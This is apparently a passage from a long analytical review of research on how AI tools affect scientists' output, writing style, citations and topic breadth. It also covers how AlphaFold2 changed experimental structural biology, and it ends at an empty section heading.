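Kusumegi and colleagues assumed that an author adopted AI in the month she first posted a flagged paper and used it from then on. For comparison, they took authors with no flagged papers and gave each a random "adoption" date. All the authors had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021, so the results don't cover newcomers. The main analysis also left out the core AI fields, where the number of papers was growing fast anyway.

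The table shows how much adopters' monthly output rose relative to the comparison group.

| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| White names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

The 43.0% figure is from the main text, but the supplement gives 37.7% for that group and 43.0% for everyone with an East Asian name. In a separate calculation, the gain on arXiv was 0.83 papers a year, for authors who had averaged 2.38 in 2022.

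Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the differences between groups to language. Most prominent journals publish in English, and someone who writes it as a second language may spend days on phrasing that takes a native speaker hours, so a tool that fixes the phrasing saves her more time. The researchers couldn't observe anyone's native language, so they used the location of authors' institutions and software that guesses ethnicity from names. The software tends to class uncertain names as white, so the white group probably includes some non-native speakers, and the true gap could be wider.

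### A rise that random flags can also produce

In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (May 2026), the French economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet showed that this way of dating adoption creates an apparent rise even if AI has no effect.

Suppose that each month, a random half of 1,000 scientists post two papers each and the rest post none, for an average of one. AI has no effect on anyone, and the detector flags 20% of papers by chance. Of the 500 scientists who post two papers in a given month, 320 have neither flagged (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) and 180 have at least one flagged. The 820 scientists without a flag that month, including the 500 who post nothing, post 640 papers, or 0.78 each.

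The month before a scientist's first flag is by definition a month without one, so she posts an average of 0.78 papers in it. After her first flag, that restriction no longer applies, so her average returns to 1 and her output appears to have risen by 28%. The comparison group doesn't correct the error, because scientists who never get a flag stay at an average of 0.78 papers a month.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors for whom AI had no effect on output. When they dated each author's adoption of AI from the first paper flagged for AI use, a standard statistical test wrongly found a positive effect 99.8% of the time. When they chose adoption dates at random, the test did so 4.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

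They also rebuilt the arXiv analysis, replacing the detector with rules that contain no information about AI use. The percentages below are converted from the paper's logarithmic scale.

| What triggered "adoption" | Average rise in output afterwards |
|---|---|
| The AI detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| The AI detector, applied to papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |

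According to RITM, Renault's research institute, the journal PNAS has since published the critique.

Kusumegi and colleagues replied in August 2026 in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the artefact exists but argue that it doesn't account for the whole rise. If AI did raise output, adopters would post more papers from then on and so attract more random flags, and part of the real effect would show up in the random-flag test.

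They then compared their detector with random flags applied to the same share of papers, 14.7%. Output after the first flag, relative to the month before it, was about 13% higher with the detector than with the random flags. With a stricter threshold, which counts only abstracts with α above 0.5, the difference was about 20%.

Two of their other tests estimate the size of the association more directly. In the first, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared these adopters' output in early 2024 with that in early 2022, which excludes the artificially low month. Output was 17% higher, while the same calculation on data from before ChatGPT gave roughly zero. However, this test has no comparison group, so some of the 17% may reflect a general increase in submissions.

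The second test adds future adopters to the comparison group, so both groups have the same artificially low month. The rise is then about 7%, with a confidence interval of 5% to 9%. Kusumegi and colleagues call this a lower bound on the association, because some of the comparison authors start using AI during the study and may gain from it too.

The reply makes a good case that adopters' output rose more than the artefact would predict. But it also describes the artefact as small relative to the association, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that most of the new estimates are less than half the original 36%.

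Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tests shows that AI caused the remaining increase. A biologist who has just finished her experiments may turn to a language model because she has four papers to write, but her output would have risen anyway. Choosing different dates or a different comparison group doesn't solve this problem unless the comparison authors also have papers waiting to be written.

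The artefact may also exaggerate the differences between language groups. In Renault and colleagues' tests, flagging 10% of papers at random produced a rise of about 17%, and flagging 30% produced a rise of about 55%. If authors in Asia use language models more often to polish their English, the detector will flag more of their papers, and their apparent gain will be larger even if AI helps everyone equally. The reply doesn't include new estimates by language group.

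### Peer-reviewed papers in the social sciences

More preprints do not necessarily lead to more peer-reviewed papers. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, studied journal articles in economics, psychology and the other social sciences. A version from October 2026 extends the data to the end of 2025, when language models were much better than in the period covered by Kusumegi and colleagues' data.

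Filimonovic and colleagues started with 65 terms that earlier studies had linked to AI-assisted writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry". They kept the 12 whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They classed an author as an adopter if these terms made up a larger share of her titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before. They then matched 53,709 adopters with the same number of non-adopters who had similar publication records, fields, career lengths and language backgrounds.

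The table shows how adopters have changed relative to their matches since 2022. Filimonovic and colleagues rank journals by a citation-based score, fixed at its 2019 value.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | +19% | +42% | +72% |
| Average score of the journals | no clear change | +1% | +1% |
| Score of the best journal each year | +2.2% | +4.0% | +5.0% |
| Score of the lowest-ranked journal each year | −1.8% | −2.3% | −3.3% |

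These authors had averaged 0.64 papers in 2022, so a 72% rise is about one extra paper every two years. The wider spread of journals is partly due to the higher output, since someone who publishes more papers is more likely to appear in both a very good journal and a very bad one. With the number of papers held constant, the 2025 gain at the top falls to 2.8% and the decline at the bottom is no longer clear.

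In an earlier ProMarket article, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch estimated that adopters published 15% more papers in 2023 and 36% more in 2024, in slightly better journals. The finding on journals has since weakened. When they identified adopters only from single-author papers, where it is clear who did the writing, output still rose by 52% in 2025, but the journals were no better.

Output also rose most among authors facing a language barrier. In 2025, it rose by 97% in countries whose languages are very different from English, such as China, Japan and Turkey, and by 57% in native English-speaking countries. Authors in the first group of countries also moved to journals with scores about 2% higher, with no clear change in native English-speaking countries. Output rose by 82% for early-career researchers and 64% for senior ones, and equally for men and women.

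AI may have helped some adopters with their analysis as well as their language. Researchers in fields that involve a lot of coding gained 97%, compared with 62% in fields that involve a lot of writing, though only 2% of the sample worked in the coding-heavy fields.

Filimonovic and colleagues don't date adoption by an author's first flagged paper, so they avoid the error that Renault and colleagues found. But they acknowledge a related problem, which is that their classification uses more text for authors who publish more.

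For example, suppose each paper published after 2022 has a 20% chance of containing one of the 12 terms, whether or not its author used AI, and that none of the authors had used the terms before. An author with one paper after 2022 then has a 20% chance of being counted as an adopter, while an author with five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). People who published a lot after 2022 would therefore be overrepresented among adopters. Matching authors on earlier output wouldn't prevent this, and it would make the result look more convincing because the two groups would have similar output until 2022 and then diverge.

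The same bias could make the gain appear to grow each year. The terms were most common in 2025, so authors who published a lot that year would have been especially likely to be classified as adopters. Stricter definitions still gave gains of 52% or more in 2025, but they also identify adopters from text published in the same years as the output. Filimonovic and colleagues point out that the threefold gap in output that Hao and colleagues found between AI users and other scientists has the same weakness.

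A study that doesn't depend on classifying authors by their own papers would be more convincing. That will be difficult with newer publications, because few authors may be left for a comparison group. According to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), LLM-assisted papers are already the majority in biomedicine.

### Complex prose and weaker papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether good writing still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of abstracts with a standard formula:

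complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

An abstract that averages 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about −12. At 2.2 syllables per word, the score rises by 17 points, to about 5. Language models tend to use long words, and AI-assisted abstracts had higher scores in all three archives.

An extra 20 points of complexity raised the odds that an arXiv preprint would be published in a journal or conference by about 8% if it showed no signs of AI, but lowered them by about 16% if it was AI-assisted. Promotional language also raised the odds for the first group and lowered them for the second.

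The reversal is much smaller when Kusumegi and colleagues compare preprints from the same month and field. They checked for publication only until mid-2024, so preprints from that spring, when AI-assisted writing had become more common, had almost no chance of counting as published. In the matched comparison, a 20-point increase in complexity raised the odds of publication by about 4% for preprints written without AI and lowered them by about 4% for those written with it.

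Reviewers' scores are available without waiting for publication. At ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference with 7,243 submissions in the data, the same difference in complexity was associated with a score 0.10 points higher for unassisted papers and 0.06 points lower for assisted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. The pattern seems real, but complexity was only a weak indicator of quality even before AI.

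Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that elaborate AI-written prose often hides weak research. Reviewers may instead be recognising such prose and marking it down. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that disclosing AI assistance lowered readers' ratings of a manuscript by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Publication records can't distinguish between the two explanations because they contain no measure of quality independent of reviewers.

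Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge a manuscript by its prose will rely more on the author's reputation or university. That would harm many of the people whom AI helps most, such as junior researchers in non-English-speaking countries who can now write fluent English but have no famous colleagues. As one response, they suggest having AI tools check manuscripts for inconsistent methods and unsupported claims.

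Invented references are some evidence of carelessness that doesn't depend on style. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. But *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), a study of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of poor work.

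Filimonovic and colleagues find that adopters publish in journals at least as good as before. This does not necessarily contradict Kusumegi and colleagues' result, because Filimonovic and colleagues see only papers that journals accepted, while Kusumegi and colleagues also follow manuscripts that never get published.

Suppose a psychologist used to write four manuscripts a year and publish two. With AI, she writes eight and publishes three, in the same journals as before. A study of published articles would find that her output had risen by half with no loss of quality, while a study of manuscripts would find that her success rate had dropped from 50% to 37.5%. Reviewers would also have twice as many of her manuscripts to read.

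Kusumegi and colleagues also compare papers with one another, while Filimonovic and colleagues compare authors with their own past. If an author whose work has always been weak uses AI to write more elaborately, and her research gets no worse, she would contribute to the first study's result but not to a decline in the second. The fields differ too, but the reversal on SSRN, which covers much the same subjects as Filimonovic and colleagues' data, suggests that field alone doesn't explain the difference in results.

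Journal scores are also a crude measure of quality, since a good journal can publish a poor paper. Filimonovic and colleagues describe a study by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy in which AI-assisted preprints got more views and downloads, but were neither cited more often nor published in better journals. So far, the evidence points to more papers of roughly the usual published standard, and more manuscripts that don't reach it.

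### What adopters read and cite

Kusumegi and colleagues found no sign that language models steer scientists towards the famous papers that appear often in their training data. After Bing added its chat tool, the papers its users opened became about two months newer, relative to those opened by Google's users, and had fewer citations. Bing's users also opened more books.

Adopters' own reference lists changed in similar ways. They cited 11.9% more books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% fewer citations. The last two results are related, because newer works have had less time to collect citations.

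The finding on newer works is the most reliable. When Kusumegi and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted papers by the same first or last author, the differences in books and citations mostly disappeared. Assisted papers still cited works that were about three to seven months newer, although one of the six comparisons was not statistically significant. A scientist who cites more books after adopting AI may have moved to a topic with more books about it.

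Individual scientists are citing newer and less famous work, which suggests that each is drawing on a wider range of sources. But they could all be citing the same new papers, and averages for each author would not show that.

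## What publication records show about the range of topics

Researchers have to compare whole sets of papers to find out whether scientists are crowding into the same few subjects, because scientists could be doing so even if they were all citing newer work. Hao and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind, which *Nature* published in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study scientists who use AI, not those who develop it. They concluded that AI helps individual scientists but narrows science as a whole.

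### Finding the AI papers

Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT to recognise AI papers by their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from the six sciences that had appeared in eight well-known AI journals and conferences. They then used it to find other journals and conferences that publish mostly AI research, and retrained it on papers from those. The final version flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

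Twelve experts checked a sample of 1,320 papers, with three of them judging each paper. The model had an F1 score of 0.875 against their judgments, the score a model would get if it found 87.5% of the AI papers and was right about 87.5% of the papers it flagged. Wrongly flagged papers would make the AI group look more like the rest, so they would probably hide differences between the groups rather than create them.

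A bigger problem is that many scientists use AI without mentioning it in the abstract. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, searched about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*. They found AI methods in 2.1% of the abstracts and 7.6% of the full texts, though they warn that the full-text search may produce more false alarms. Hao and colleagues' AI papers are therefore mainly those in which AI is prominent, and their comparison group probably includes many papers that use AI less prominently.

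Most of these papers also have little to do with chatbots. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers date from 2023 or later. Hao and colleagues got similar results from those papers alone, but they call that analysis preliminary.

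### Advantages for individual scientists

Scientists who had published at least one AI paper produced 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who hadn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. This compares different people, and anyone who publishes a lot has more chances to publish an AI paper. Hao and colleagues also compared more similar scientists and found a much smaller gap.

| Scientists compared | Adopters' papers per year, relative to others | Adopters' citations per year, relative to others |
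|---|---|---|
| All | 3.02 times | 4.84 times |
| Published every year for at least five years | 2.40 times | 3.88 times |
| Published every year for at least ten years | 2.41 times | 4.31 times |
| Similar first three years, tenth year compared | 1.10 times | 1.24 times |

For the last row, Hao and colleagues matched scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had done about equally well until then but never adopted it. An advantage of 10% is much smaller than the threefold difference in papers, and even 10% may be too high, because the comparison group included only scientists who never published an AI paper, and people who published little after their third year were more likely to meet that condition.

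Junior scientists who adopted AI also became project leaders sooner, after an average of 7.33 years compared with 8.70 years for the others. Hao and colleagues treat the last author of a paper as its leader, which is the usual convention in these sciences.

Some of that difference may arise because most adopters started their careers recently. A scientist who started in 2012 and was leading a project by 2025 took at most 13 years to get there, whereas one who started in 1985 could have taken 30. Hao and colleagues also count scientists as adopters if they published their first AI paper after becoming leaders, when it could no longer have sped up their promotion.

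Teams on AI papers had 1.33 fewer members on average than teams on other papers. They had 1.99 junior scientists instead of 2.89, and 3.58 established ones instead of 4.01. AI may be doing work that junior scientists used to do. The difference could also arise because a project that analyses existing data probably needs fewer people than one that grows cells or collects rocks, with or without AI. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

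### How knowledge extent works

To measure collective breadth, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each science. They used equal numbers because a larger sample is more likely to contain unusual papers. They placed the papers using SPECTER 2.0, the successor to Cohan and colleagues' model, and measured how far each one lay from the average position of its sample:

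knowledge extent = distance from the average position to the farthest paper

They repeated this 1,000 times with new samples and compared the medians.

The measure depends heavily on outliers because only the farthest paper counts. If 999 papers lie within 3 units of the centre and one lies 12 units away, the extent is about 12, and it would be the same if the 999 were much closer together.

Hao and colleagues found that the extent of topics covered by AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. They also measured entropy, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly over a field. AI papers had lower entropy in all six sciences, so outliers alone don't explain the result.

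The samples span 45 years, and most of the AI papers are recent. The other papers therefore include more subjects that have gone out of fashion, which could make them look broader. This can't be the whole explanation, because AI papers also covered a narrower range of topics among papers published since 2023.

### Narrow AI papers and a narrower science

Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". Bazzichi and colleagues repeat the figure as a narrowing of the topics studied, and Riddle (2026), in *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*, told radio listeners that AI-assisted work seemed to shrink the volume of topics by nearly 5%. Zhao (2026), in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, more accurately reports that AI papers covered 4.6% less territory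 than conventional studies. The 4.63% figure compares these two groups of papers, not science before and after AI.

The difference is easiest to see in a field whose topics lie along a line. Before AI, the field has five papers, at positions 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Three AI papers then appear. The table shows the knowledge extent of each group in three possible cases.

| Case | AI papers | Other papers | Whole field |
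|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | none | 20 | 20 |
| AI papers are added at 10, 20 and 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| AI papers are added at 50, 60 and 70 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Authors at 0, 20 and 40 switch to AI and move to 10, 20 and 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When new AI papers are added to the existing ones, they cover half as wide a range of topics as the other papers, but the field stays as broad as before or becomes broader. The field narrows only in the last case, where AI papers replace papers at its edges. Hao and colleagues' comparison would show no difference there, because the other papers have become narrower too. A gap between AI papers and other papers therefore doesn't prove that a field has narrowed, and a field can narrow without one.

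The direct effect must also have been small so far. AI papers make up 0.75% of the total. If each one replaced a typical paper, and AI papers lie 4.63% closer to the centre on average, the average distance for all papers would fall by about 0.035%. The effect could grow, because AI use is rising quickly. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that, among 2024 works reporting a method, 10.7% used AI in the physical sciences and engineering, compared with 4.4% in the life sciences and 3.8% in the health sciences. If AI papers made up 10% of the total, the average distance would fall by just under 0.5%.

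AI could have a larger indirect effect if it also changed what other scientists study. Zhao reports that Hao and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which popular problems lead people to build large datasets, the datasets make AI useful, and the resulting advances attract more scientists to the same problems. James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, told Riddle that this is harmless if one person does it but becomes a "public goods problem" if everyone does. The loop is plausible, but comparing AI papers with other papers can't test for it, because it would affect both groups.

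### Shared methods and shared wording

AI papers might also look alike because they describe similar methods, even if they cover as many subjects as other papers. Suppose four papers lie at (0,0), (0,6), (8,0) and (8,6), where the first coordinate represents the subject and the second represents the method. Each lies 5 units from their average position, so their extent is 5. If AI papers cover the same two subjects but all use a method at 3, they lie at (0,3) and (8,3), and their extent is 4, which is 20% smaller.

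Much less than this could explain the actual gap of 4.63%. Distances in such a space combine as squares, as in Pythagoras's theorem, so a distance 4.63% shorter has a square about 9% smaller. If differences in method made up 9% of the squared distance between an ordinary paper and the centre, and AI papers didn't differ in method at all, that alone could produce the whole gap.

Hao and colleagues' method may make AI papers look less varied than they are. They picked out AI papers by their titles and abstracts and then measured how varied that same text was, and any group chosen for its wording will tend to look less varied. SPECTER, the model they used for the measurement, was also trained on citations, so it may place AI papers closer together because they tend to cite the same kind of work. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that almost 75% of AI-based works cite at least one paper from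 computer science, compared with less than 30% of other works.

Castro-Torres and colleagues counted topics rather than calculating distances between texts. They covered more than 140 million works from about 2002 onwards, using the topic labels in OpenAlex, the database that Hao and colleagues also used. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI-based works than among other works. The gap was smaller in a few fields, including education and computer science, but the share was higher among AI-based works in every field.

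Labels can also mix subject and method. In medicine, Hao and colleagues found that one of the most common OpenAlex labels on AI papers was "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition", which names a technique. Still, a 20-point gap is large, and the two groups of researchers identified AI papers in different ways. AI papers probably cover a narrower range of subjects than other papers, though it is hard to say by how much.

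A fairer comparison would be with papers that share some other method. Papers that use electron microscopes, for instance, presumably cover a narrower range of topics than a random sample of all papers, but that wouldn't show that microscopes narrow science. Hao and colleagues used nanotechnology papers as a comparison when they studied citations, and measuring the extent of those papers could show whether AI is unusually narrow for a new technology. Researchers could also delete the sentences about methods from every abstract and measure the extent again.

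### Data-rich topics

Hao and colleagues think AI papers are narrower because AI needs data, which would be a form of the streetlight effect. They divided the papers into 1,883 topics and counted how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appeared in each. AI was more common in topics where these words were frequent. The correlation was 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since then, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of AI papers in a topic was almost unrelated to the funding or citations the topic received.

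Counting words is a crude way to measure how much data a topic has, partly because papers that use AI often mention datasets. If the count includes those papers, a topic can look rich in data because many of its scientists use AI.

Hao and colleagues also divided topics into ten groups by how much data they seemed to have, and AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers within every group. If AI papers were narrow only because they cluster in data-rich topics, most of the gap should have disappeared within these groups. Something else must contribute, and shared methods are one possibility.

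How to respond to the gap depends on its cause. Zhao quotes the psychologist Zhicheng Lin, who wants larger and better datasets in fields that have made little use of AI. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* likewise recommends incentives for research in data-poor areas. Both proposals make sense if a lack of data keeps AI out of those areas, but they would do little if the gap comes from the way AI papers are worded.

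It is also uncertain how much a field loses when it narrows. Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between knowledge extent and how often papers were cited or how disruptive they were. A paper is disruptive if later scientists cite it instead of the earlier work it built on. Hao and colleagues take this result as a sign that breadth does no harm, but it is not evidence that breadth helps. They acknowledge that a narrower focus could benefit replication and produce solid answers sooner, but warn that scientists may settle for a good explanation and never find a better one.

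### Lonely crowds

Hao and colleagues also looked at what happens after an AI paper appears. For each paper, they took the later papers that cite it and counted how often those cite one another:

engagement = actual citations among the later papers / possible citations among them

Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. It was 22% lower among papers that cite AI work. For example, ten papers form 45 pairs, and if one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement 22% lower than that would mean about seven pairs instead of nine. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", because many scientists gather around a popular paper without building on each other's work.

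Citations were also spread less evenly among AI papers than among other papers. The most-cited 22% of AI papers received 80% of the citations to AI papers. On the Gini scale, where 0 means every paper gets the same number of citations and 1 means a single paper gets them all, AI papers scored 0.754 and other papers 0.690.

Low engagement can also be interpreted more favourably. Suppose a computer scientist publishes a program that outlines cells in microscope images. A botanist and a cancer researcher both use it and cite it, but they have no reason to cite each other. Engagement is low in this case because the tool is useful in many fields. Hao and colleagues also found that the papers citing an AI paper are spread 3.46% more widely around it than the papers citing other work, which fits this interpretation. A tool that appears in a narrow set of papers could therefore support a wide range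 of research.

Hao and colleagues' evidence that lonely crowds duplicate each other's work is weaker. They examined 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same work. Pairs that didn't cite each other were typically 18% farther apart than pairs that did, but the closest pairs without a citation between them were 77% closer together than the closest pairs with one. The researchers interpret this as a sign that some scientists repeat research without knowing about each other. But about 539 million pairs had no citation between them and only 52 million had one, so the larger group had about ten times as many chances to contain an extremely close pair.

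Hao and colleagues say they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between AI adoption and scientific impact. The same caution applies to the range of topics, because scientists choose whether to use AI, and those already working on crowded topics may be more likely to use it.

### Studies that link AI to novelty

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reached a more encouraging result. They compared about 700,000 AI papers with 430,000 others, all published between 2004 and 2024. They measured each paper's novelty by whether its reference list combined journals that scientists rarely cite together and, separately, by whether it introduced a new phrase that at least one later paper reused.

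After adjusting for field, year, team size and similar factors, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations, and 5.0 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. Without these adjustments, AI papers were slightly less likely to introduce a new phrase.

These advantages also varied with how scientists used AI. Papers that applied an existing AI model had a 19.1-point advantage in unusual combinations and a 2.3-point advantage in new phrases. For papers that adapted a model to a particular problem, the advantages were 12.0 and 10.2 points. Scientists who adapt a model to their own question may be more likely to come up with new concepts than those who use an existing model as it is.

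Ding and colleagues' result is compatible with Hao and colleagues', because a paper can be unusual on its own while resembling other AI papers. Suppose ten medical researchers each cite a different medical journal alongside the same AI conference. Each reference list contains a rare combination, but all ten papers are novel in the same way. Doshi and Hauser saw the same pattern in fiction.

Castro-Torres and colleagues' data support this explanation. AI papers cite computer science far more often than other papers do, but in most fields they are no more likely to cite other disciplines outside their own. Much of their advantage in unusual combinations may therefore come from adding computer science to an otherwise ordinary reference list.

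A disagreement about disruption is harder to resolve. Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, describe a 2025 study by Liu, Xie, Shen and Wu of more than 32 million papers published up to 2019. Liu and colleagues found that papers making more use of AI terms or AI knowledge were more novel and more disruptive. Hao and colleagues, however, found that AI papers were less disruptive than others, though they received more citations.

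Safari and Babaei suggest that AI may expand research when it is part of the method but make papers more uniform when scientists use it to search and write. This could explain why results from before and after ChatGPT differ. It doesn't explain the conflict over disruption, since most of Hao and colleagues' data also come from before ChatGPT and concern AI as a method. However, the two groups counted AI use differently, and Hao and colleagues covered only the natural sciences. Applying both definitions of an AI paper to the same papers would show whether the difference in counting accounts for the disagreement.

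### Journals after ChatGPT

Safari and Babaei examined whether research in information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing, had changed since ChatGPT's release. They took 13,847 articles published from 2020 to 2025 in 44 leading journals and used the same SPECTER model as Hao and colleagues to measure how far each lay from the ten most similar articles of the previous two years. They counted an article as novel if it lay far from those ten.

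They then compared articles whose first authors worked in mainly English-speaking countries with articles from elsewhere. Before 2023, articles from elsewhere were 0.20 standard deviations more novel. Afterwards, that lead shrank by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to about 7 places in a ranking of 100 articles, leaving the two groups almost equal.

Language models may be responsible, since people who write in a second language have more reason to use them, but Safari and Babaei didn't observe who used one. If language models caused the change, it should look larger when counted from 2024, because many articles published in 2023 must have been written before ChatGPT came out. Instead it was smaller, at 0.14. Among the 1,079 authors who published both before and after 2022, the estimate was also 0.14 but could have been due to chance (p = 0.104), so some of the change may come from new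 authors entering the field.

The measure is also based only on titles and abstracts. If a language model rewrites an unusual abstract in standard terms, the article may appear less novel even though the research is the same. Scientists would then present their work in less varied ways, which matters less than if they studied a narrower range of topics.

The study also cannot show whether the field as a whole became less novel. Safari and Babaei scored each article relative to others from the same year, so the scores show only differences between groups. If every article were half as far from its predecessors, the scores would stay the same. They had good reason to compare articles within a year, because the number of earlier articles grows over time and a new article is then more likely to have a close neighbour.

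Most work on the latest AI tools has the opposite limitation because it measures what the tools suggest but not what scientists publish. For example, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that ideas from AI agents were more concentrated than human papers in the same area.

To find out whether science is narrowing, researchers would have to measure all of a field's papers each year, whether or not they used AI. Bao and colleagues apply a suitable measure to 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. They calculate the average distance of a field's papers from their centre and divide it by the previous year's figure. A ratio of 0.98 would mean that the field had become 2% narrower in a year. A single unusual paper hardly affects the ratio, because it is based on the average distance instead of the largest.

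Changes in funding or fashion can also narrow a field, so narrowing alone would not prove that AI was the cause. Researchers could compare fields that adopted AI early with similar fields that adopted it late, and check whether their range of topics had been changing at the same rate before either group adopted it. If AI narrows science, the early adopters should start to narrow first.

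## How AlphaFold2 changed which proteins are studied

Scientists choose whether to use AI, so publication records rarely show what they would have studied without it. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, offers a better test. AlphaFold2 became available to almost the whole field at once in July 2021, and it gave biologists far more new information about some proteins than about others.

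### What a structure costs

Proteins speed up chemical reactions in the cell, carry signals and form tissue. Each one is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, called its structure. The structure determines what can attach to the protein, so chemists use structures to design drugs. Saquinavir, for example, blocks an enzyme that HIV needs to copy itself. Researchers determined the enzyme's structure in 1989, and chemists then designed molecules to fit into it.

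Biologists can cheaply read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but finding the protein's shape has traditionally required an experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they purify the protein, grow it into crystals, fire X-rays at the crystals and work out the shape from how the rays scatter. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they freeze many copies of the protein and combine hundreds of thousands of images into a three-dimensional map. One structure can take months or years, and Mohnen and Gans put the cost at $100,000 to $300,000. In one large American programme, researchers determined structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins they selected.

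Journals require biologists to deposit the protein structures they determine in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so it is a nearly complete record of which proteins they have chosen to study in this way. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, count about 130,000 different structures deposited since the early 1970s. Fewer than 0.1% of proteins with known sequences have a structure in the archive. Experimenters have favoured proteins that matter in disease, are easy to crystallise or resemble proteins with known structures.

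### What AlphaFold2 predicts

AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of Google DeepMind's system, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It relies mainly on evidence from evolution. Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein, and if two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably lie close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold2 learned to predict shapes from this evidence by training on about 170,000 experimental structures.

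Every two years, organisers of a contest test prediction programs on protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. They treat a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Until 2016, the winners' average rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. When the score is above 70, the predicted path of the protein chain is usually reliable. But Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 placed with very high confidence were clearly out of position. AlphaFold2 also tends to predict one default shape, whereas many proteins change shape when a drug or another protein attaches to them. Berkeley Lab, some of whose scientists took part in the comparison,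 describes the predictions as very useful hypotheses whose details still need experimental confirmation.

On 22 July 2021, DeepMind made the program's code and about 365,000 predicted structures freely available, including structures for nearly every human protein. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins. Few biologists had expected such an advance before the contest results came out in November 2020, so they had little time to adjust their plans before the release.

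The release of AlphaFold2 works as a natural experiment, an event outside scientists' control that affects some cases more than others. Its predictions added little information about proteins that already had an experimental structure and a great deal about those that didn't. Economists can therefore compare these two groups of proteins instead of comparing scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't.

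### Experimenters kept experimenting

Hill and Stein found no drop in the number of new experimental structures after AlphaFold2's release, although a drop would be expected if predictions could replace experiments. They examined 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, after removing near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid-19 virus. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so biologists weren't just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing papers on experimental structures at about the same rate.

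One explanation is that experiments still reveal things that predictions don't. Another is that structural biologists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, even if it has become less useful. Hill and Stein think the steady flow of papers in leading journals is some evidence against the second, though the referees are often structural biologists themselves.

AlphaFold2 changed how crystallographers did their experiments. They usually take the structure of a similar protein as a template and adjust it until it fits the X-ray data, because the pattern of scattered X-rays doesn't reveal a structure directly. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins need to share at least 30% of their sequence. A structure predicted by AlphaFold2 can also serve as a template, even when nobody has solved the structure of a similar protein.

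Before AlphaFold2's release, crystallographers used templates about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar solved protein than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. When crystallographers named the template they used, it was an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures without a similar solved protein, compared with about 10% of the others. The timing and the named templates make this the clearest evidence that AlphaFold2 helped experimenters instead of replacing them.

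### More papers on neglected proteins

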